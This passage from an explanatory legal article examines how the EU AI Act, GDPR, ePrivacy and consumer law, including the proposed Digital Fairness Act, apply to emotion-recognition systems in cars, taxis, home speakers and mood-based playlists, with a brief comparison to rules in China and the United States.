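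| Delivery van with the same feature | Yes | Yes, except for medical or safety reasons | Only if the exception applies | The employer, if the exception applies |
| Taxi that reads a passenger's face | Yes | No, if it ignores the driver | Yes | The taxi company or self-employed driver |
| Family speaker that judges tone of voice | Yes | No | Yes | The maker if it is also a deployer, otherwise nobody |
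| Playlist based on listening history | No | No | No | Nobody |

The same model could be used as a private car and a delivery van. The ban applies to selling a system specifically for use at work, so the carmaker can still sell the mood feature to private buyers. A business that buys the car for its couriers would need to be able to turn the feature off. Once the high-risk duties apply, a business that relied on the safety exception instead would also have to tell its couriers and their representatives before using the system.

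A taxi is a workplace for its driver but usually not for its passenger. A camera above the mirror, like the one in BMW's iX, has both in view. The company would have to keep the software from analysing the driver's emotions, for example by having it ignore that part of the image. It would also have to tell everyone in the back about the system, and a notice in the booking app would reach only the person who booked. If the camera starts when the door opens, a message on a screen behind the seat might come too late, so a sign on the door would be safer. A blind passenger might need a spoken notice.

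The maker of the family speaker has the high-risk duties, and the parents have none. However, the speaker also picks up the voices of cleaners and carers, for whom the house is a workplace. If a care agency installed the speaker for a patient, the agency would be the deployer. It would have to inform the patient and visitors and keep the speaker from assessing the agency's staff.

The AI Act regulates the playlist least, although it might affect someone's mood as much as the other systems do. The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, so they wouldn't apply to a car that played soothing music to every driver in a traffic jam. The service that recommended brooding songs because they kept people listening would face little risk under the Act unless a regulator could prove manipulation and significant harm.

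### Data protection

The GDPR also applies to the playlist, because a listening history is personal data. A company that decides why and how to process personal data must tell people its purposes. This partly makes up for the weak notice under the AI Act, because a streaming service must disclose that it uses listening history to estimate mood, and a taxi company must disclose that it uses faces to choose advertisements.

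The company also needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests. The GDPR gives special protection to data about health, but not automatically to data about emotions. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that this protection can extend to information from which someone can deduce a protected characteristic. A service that labelled a listener "probably depressed" would therefore probably be processing health data and would usually need her explicit consent. Labelling her "sad this evening" might not trigger this rule, though a year of such labels could.

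Under the ePrivacy Directive, companies generally need consent to read information from a user's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Europe's data protection authorities count connected cars as such devices. A driver who asks for calming music has arguably requested the sensing it requires, but she hasn't requested the use of those readings for advertising. Under the GDPR, she can also object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop.

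The GDPR doesn't always require someone to inform guests and passengers. Like the AI Act, it exempts people's purely personal activities. A company that receives a guest's voice on its servers has to inform her, even if the family doesn't. But if a car analyses faces on board and deletes the results without the maker ever having access to them, there may be no company that has to inform the passenger. Her data are then fairly safe, but the car can still change her mood without her knowing why.

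### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

For the warranty offer, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may be more useful than the AI Act. It bans practices that are misleading, aggressive or contrary to professional diligence if they are likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that they would not otherwise have taken. It does not require proof of significant harm. Knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a consumer's judgment can count as an aggressive practice.

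The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive includes an example close to mood targeting, in which a trader learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements to that mood. An adult who is tense after a bad merge is less vulnerable than that teenager. The seller could also argue that if 200 of 206 buyers would have bought anyway, the timing didn't change the average consumer's decision.

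In the *Compass Banca* case (2024), about a company that offered insurance together with loans, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair an average consumer's decisions. But it held that presenting the two products together wasn't automatically unfair. A regulator could use the first point against a carmaker that offers warranties to drivers its cars have calmed, and the carmaker could use the second in its defence.

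On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace this directive with the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would turn the directive's rules into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe a ban on dark patterns (interfaces designed to mislead or pressure users) and rules on addictive design. They see significant advances but find parts of the proposal unclear.

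Rules on addictive design could matter most for services trained on engagement, which the AI Act barely covers. If they applied to the brooding playlist, a regulator might be able to examine how the service keeps people listening without proving that it reads their emotions. The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it, and they may change it considerably.

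### Rules in China and the United States

China and the United States have rules that cover some of the same systems. China's 2021 rules on automotive data encourage companies to process data inside the vehicle and to keep collection off on each drive unless the driver turns it on, which would be a stronger protection than the EU's notice if carmakers followed it. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, so they could apply to the playlist. The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In January 2025 it accused General Motors of sharing data on drivers' locations and behaviour without proper consent. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they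 collect scans of face geometry or voiceprints, but its law wouldn't cover a system that measured only heart rate. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots exempts voice-controlled speakers only if they neither maintain a relationship with the user nor produce responses likely to cause an emotional reaction, so a speaker designed to comfort people could lose the exemption.
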